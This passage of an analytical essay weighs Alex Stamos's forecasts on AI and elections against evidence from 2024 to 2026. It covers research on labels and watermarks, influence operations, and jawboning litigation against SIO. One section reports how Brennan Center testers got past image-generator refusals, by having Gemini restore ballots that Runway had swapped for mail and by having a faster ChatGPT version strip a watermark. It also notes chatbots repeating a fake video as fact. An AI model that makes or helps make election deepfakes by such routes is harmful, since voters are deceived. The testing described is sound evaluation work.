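An American case followed in August 2024, when Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at her rally near Detroit. Thousands of people had attended, and other cameras had filmed them. The claim was easy to disprove for the reason Stamos gave about presidential deepfakes, that everyone was watching. If a candidate for county office denies a genuine recording, there may be no other witnesses or footage to disprove the denial.

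The best experimental evidence comes from Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who surveyed more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Respondents learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then saw the politician dismiss it as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video. This supports Stamos's claim that the dividend exists but counts against his "nihilistic age", since most people still trusted what they saw. However, the experiments predate easily made realistic AI video, so denying a real video may work better now.

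Denying real events can also do damage without any AI. In the August 2024 podcast, Stamos argued that Republicans who had convinced themselves that Russia's 2016 hack was a hoax had no reason to train their staff against the next one. He said Biden's campaign used physical security keys and resisted the Iranian phishing. If he is right, that denial did Trump's campaign more damage in 2024 than any deepfake is known to have done.

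### Did AI change votes?

Two reviews of the 2024 elections, one by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) and one by the Munich Security Conference, concluded that AI had not had the dramatic effect many people predicted. Their findings count against the most alarming forecasts, but less against Stamos's, because he had said in advance that AI was unlikely to change minds about the presidential candidates.

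Reviews of this kind can document known incidents, trace how far a fake spread and compare the result with the polls. They cannot show how an election would have gone without AI, or count messages in private chats and text that nobody recognised as AI-written. A slow loss of trust in genuine evidence would not show up in one year's results either.

They are least informative about the small races that worried him. In a House district where 200,000 people vote and the winner leads by 2,000, the result would be reversed if just over 1,000 voters switched sides, about half a per cent of those who voted. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is too large to detect such a change. There is no evidence that AI decided any such race in 2024, but we probably would not have evidence even if it had.

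### The 2026 midterms

By the summer before the midterms, Chinese use of AI had become more elaborate. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, edit an image of a data centre and produce code for logging in to several platforms automatically. They also invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, a tactic that OpenAI thought was new. OpenAI's listing for an event on the report gives the subjects as data centres, tariffs and technological competition with China, so the propaganda was about policy rather than candidates. The accounts used automated personas like those Stamos described, but to support someone who already had an audience, which takes less effort than building one.

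An Iranian operation placed almost 100 stories under the names of reporters who did not exist. This supports Stamos's forecast that Iran would remain active. It is weak evidence for his argument about volume, because a small staff could write 100 stories by hand, and the scenario in the Senate statement involved 100,000 pieces. The technique is also older than generative AI, since Russia's Inside Syria Media Center used it.

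The case that adds most to Stamos's account is a fake video of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the US Senate, whose content AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated as fact. Stamos had assumed that prominent candidates were fairly safe because journalists and experts would expose a fake, and that the danger lay in races where voters never heard the correction. A Senate race in Texas gets plenty of coverage, but a voter who asks an AI tool about a rumour may now get the fake back as an answer, even if a correction is available elsewhere. His 2023 forecasts dealt with AI as a means of making propaganda and did not include the risk of AI tools repeating it to voters. The tools' mistake does not show how many Texans saw the video or whether it changed any votes.

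## What did Stamos advise governments, platforms and campaigns to do?

Stamos ended his November 2023 Senate statement with five recommendations to Congress, although he thought much of the work would fall to social media platforms and the companies that build AI models. He did not expect any single measure to solve the problem, and he called public education "the best remedy". Since then, Congress has acted most clearly on his recommendation about sexual imagery, the only one that was not about elections.

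### Laws he asked Congress to pass

Stamos first asked for outside researchers to have access to platform data. Twitter had cancelled the agreements that let universities download public posts in bulk. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would have required large platforms to provide access to public posts and to basic figures such as views and interactions. Stamos argued that with this access, researchers could again find foreign campaigns and AI-made manipulation.

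This access matters more now that propagandists can use AI to vary their posts instead of copying the same text. An investigator can learn very little from one well-written post, but a thousand accounts that opened in the same week and share the same links stand out, whether a person or AI wrote their posts. Researchers would still have no access to private chats. The main objection is privacy, since people who post in public may not expect a university to collect and analyse what they write. Conservative critics were already calling SIO's work mass surveillance. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

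Stamos also wanted Congress to state that ordinary people can sue for libel over photorealistic AI fakes that harm their reputation, and to ban generative AI from regulated political ads. The right to sue would not help a victim who cannot find the culprit, or one targeted by someone running a persona from Tehran, who will not appear in an American court. The ad ban would stop a campaign from using AI even to tidy the background of a photograph, yet allow a deceptive clip made with ordinary editing software. Because federal advertising rules deal mainly with paid messages, the ban might also have missed Stamos's own example, the fake pictures of Trump that the DeSantis campaign posted on Twitter.

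In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI in campaign ads. It said its existing ban on fraudulently speaking in a rival's name applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The next month a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content about elections, because the law probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A complete federal ban would face the same challenge.

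Stamos asked senators not to forget the victims of fake nudes and to give priority to laws against child sexual abuse material, a growing problem with openly available AI tools. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups object that the deadline will lead platforms to delete posts before checking the complaints, so people could use false complaints to remove lawful posts. The law was probably easier to pass than Stamos's election proposals because it does not require anyone to decide which political messages are deceptive.

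### Watermarks, labels and detection

Stamos recommended that platforms and AI developers start with provenance standards, which he thought watermarks and disclosure rules could build on. He asked Congress to help pay for free, open-source detection tools and to protect companies from lawsuits when they label or remove suspected fakes in good faith.

US law already protects most good-faith removals, so this liability shield would matter mainly for labels, which are a company's own speech. But detection tools make mistakes. If a platform wrongly labels a genuine recording as AI-made, the politician in it gains an excuse, and the shield could leave whoever published the recording with no remedy.

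Stamos was wary of relying on watermarks because people can make fakes with open-source tools that do not add them, and those fakes may look more legitimate once other fakes are marked. Suppose 20 of every 100 political images are AI fakes, and half of the fakes come from tools that add a visible mark. Ten of the 90 unmarked images are then fake, so the chance that an unmarked image is fake falls from 20% to about 11%. Viewers would be right to trust unmarked images slightly more, but that trust would also benefit the ten unmarked fakes. These probably include the work of the most determined deceivers, who chose their tools to avoid the mark.

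Once people expect genuine photographs to carry a provenance record, they may doubt a real picture from an old phone that has none. Stamos acknowledged this problem with existing media and devices but still considered provenance an essential first step.

A label may also fail when people read and believe it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no author's name. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

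Of the participants who saw an authorship label, 92% believed it. The labels made no significant difference to how far participants' opinions moved, how accurate they found the message or whether they intended to share it. The AI label changed the persuasive effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). If it did make the messages less persuasive, the reduction was probably less than a fifth.

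This is strong evidence about written arguments, but it does not transfer easily to deepfakes. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and they corrected factual errors in the messages. An argument about paying athletes can be equally good whoever wrote it, but a video of a candidate taking a bribe matters only if the event happened. A label that people believe could therefore reduce the video's influence much more than the argument's. The experiment also did not test Stamos's worry that labelling some content would make people trust unlabelled fakes.

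Labels and watermarks also depend on AI companies applying them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, ran between February and October 2026. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims of election fraud in text, though they made some factual errors. But every tool the researchers asked for deceptive images, video or audio produced convincing fakes. One fake showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another was a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

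Some of the safeguards were easy to get around. When the researchers asked the image and video generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which changed the mail back to ballots. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, but a faster version removed it on request.

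When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI, which had refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting, now produced one with some garbled text. ChatGPT had improved and now answered requests for images of election fraud with cartoons. Ahmed recommends that companies treat elections as a sensitive subject and apply the same safeguards to every version of a product. These results weaken Stamos's 2023 assumption that people making election deepfakes would avoid the big companies' tools, because by 2026 those tools would often produce them.

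Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-made media, including images they had generated themselves. They failed even after a California law took effect in August 2026 requiring AI companies to provide provenance data for their images and free public detection tools. The law may still be working, because a dedicated tool can read data attached to a file, while a chatbot may judge the picture only by its appearance. But voters may well ask a chatbot instead, and AI tools had already repeated the fake Talarico video as fact.

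All this strengthens Stamos's case against relying on technology but does not prove that public education works better. He told senators that existing media literacy courses would need updating. The evidence on teaching is mixed, since warnings can make chatbots less persuasive but lessons about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine videos. Judging by the label experiment, people may find a message just as persuasive when they know AI wrote it. Teaching people how to check a claim therefore looks more promising than teaching them to spot AI. Ahmed suggests habits that don't require voters to recognise a fake, such as distrusting any photo or clip about voting that has no clear source and asking the local election office how to cast a ballot.

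### Campaigns and election officials

None of the five recommendations in the Senate statement is addressed to campaigns or election officials. The statement mentions campaigns mainly as advertisers whose use of AI Congress should restrict. Stamos's remarks on the Iranian hack of 2024 imply more practical advice, that campaigns should train staff to recognise phishing and use physical security keys. A security key is a small device needed to log in, so a hacker cannot get in with a stolen password alone. Keys would not stop deepfakes, but they make email thefts like those of 2016 and 2024 much harder.

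Stamos wanted to forbid officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful posts, and to let law enforcement share evidence of foreign campaigns. His recommendation does not settle whether a county clerk could tell Facebook that a post gives the wrong closing time for the polls, since the clerk is not in law enforcement and the post may be a local resident's mistake.

### Government pressure on platforms

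Stamos took jawboning, or government pressure on platforms to remove speech, seriously as a threat to free speech, even though his own group was accused of helping the government do it. He asked Congress to pass a law that would ban the practice, authorise the sharing of evidence about foreign operations, and recognise the First Amendment rights of researchers outside government. Sharing information is hard to separate from applying pressure, because a company may feel pressured by a list of posts from an official who can investigate it, even if the official makes no threat.

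The Supreme Court had a chance to draw that line in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A lower court ordered the government to stop coercing platforms. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

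To have standing, plaintiffs must show an injury that they can trace to the defendant and that a court could remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they also had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them again. They failed, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun to restrict the plaintiffs' COVID-19 content before the government communications at issue. The Court did not clear the government, and according to the ruling's official summary, officials "played a role in at least some" of the platforms' decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, complained that the ruling gave the government "a free pass".

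Some legal scholars who thought the case was weak still worried about the precedent. In Moderated Content's *The Supreme Court's Jawboning Decision*, Douek and Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago say that jawboning usually happens in private. Victims may need court-ordered documents to prove it, but they need standing before they can get them. Platforms also nearly always have a business reason to remove a post, which makes it hard to show that the government caused the removal. Lakier adds that, unless Congress acts, plaintiffs in these cases can realistically seek only an order against future pressure.

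This makes the statute Stamos proposed more useful than it may have looked in 2023. If Congress let people claim damages for past jawboning, they would not have to show that it would happen again. They would still have to trace the removal of their posts to an official, which would be hard under any statute. Stamos does not specify in his recommendation who could sue or what they could recover.

The ruling did help with the other half of his proposal. EPIC, a privacy group, said in its notice *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that the ruling cleared the way for officials to warn platforms about misinformation campaigns. But the government has since closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and cut back election security work at its cybersecurity agency, so fewer officials now have the job of finding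 evidence to share.

### The case against the researchers

SIO's critics made the related charge that the government had censored people through university researchers. They were attacking the Election Integrity Partnership, a project on voting rumours that SIO ran with the University of Washington and others. Renée DiResta, who helped lead the partnership and was one of the people sued, explains how it worked in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026).

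In 2020 a mostly undergraduate staff followed viral claims about voting, such as ballots being found in dumpsters, and opened a "ticket", or case file, for each one. Outsiders could send tips, and the partnership invited both the Democratic and Republican national committees to do so. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules significantly, the analysts sometimes sent the ticket to the platform. According to DiResta, platforms did nothing about two-thirds of the time, and when they did act they usually added a label.

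In May 2023, America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and several others, alleging that they had "colluded with the federal government to censor" Americans. The First Amendment restrains the government, not universities, so the accusation depended on the researchers having acted on the government's behalf. Supporters of the accusation often claimed that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. DiResta replies that this figure came from a post-election count of all tweets about the most viral rumours. The researchers also argued that they were private citizens who could tell a platform what they thought of a post, and that the platform decided what to do.

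The plaintiffs were Jim Hoft, who runs The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist. Both had also been plaintiffs in *Murthy*. Judge Terry Doughty, whose order in *Murthy* the Supreme Court had rejected, dismissed this case on 1 July 2026. He found that they lacked standing, and agreed with the defendants that the evidence gave no "factual basis" for concluding that the projects had coerced any platform to censor the plaintiffs. On Hines, he wrote that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar", as quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026).

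Hoft's case was less clear-cut, because 19 tickets contained Gateway Pundit material and the researchers sent some of them to platforms. But Facebook had labelled one post hours before it received the ticket. The evidence also showed no link between the researchers and Twitter's suspension of Hoft's account in February 2021.

Hines lost her appeal on 24 November. DiResta's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) quotes the court's account of Hines's remaining argument, which was about timing. The Democratic National Committee had sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts in September 2020, including one post by Hines, and Facebook took action against her page within a day. But there was no sign that the partnership had contacted Facebook about her. It had recorded her COVID-19 posts as outside the project's scope, and Facebook did not remove the post that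 the committee had sent.

The appeal court, like the Supreme Court in *Murthy*, ruled only on standing, not on whether the partnership's work was lawful in general. Doughty's dismissal leaves the plaintiffs free in principle to sue again. Still, the researchers' position is stronger than the government's was in *Murthy*. The plaintiffs obtained internal records and found nothing that connected the researchers to the restrictions they complained about. But the 200-page list shows how a political party could try to use such a project against its critics. The analyst's decision to set Hines's post aside was a safeguard, but it relied on the project's own judgment.

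### The end of SIO

By the time the researchers won, SIO's election work had ended. The House Judiciary Committee, led by Republican Jim Jordan, had subpoenaed Stanford for its correspondence with officials and platforms. The university spent millions of dollars on legal costs. Stamos, who was also SIO's main fundraiser, left in November 2023, the same month he advised senators. He cited the toll of the political pressure.

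In June 2024 Stanford cut several jobs and did not renew DiResta's contract. News outlets reported that it was dismantling SIO. Stanford denied this and said SIO's work would continue under new leadership. It then explained that the founding grants were running out and it was looking for more money. Its plans to continue were firmest for research on child safety, an academic journal and an annual conference. DiResta says Stanford shut SIO down, which is closer to what happened to the election research. The partnership had stopped after the 2022 midterms, and SIO did not revive it for the 2024 presidential race.
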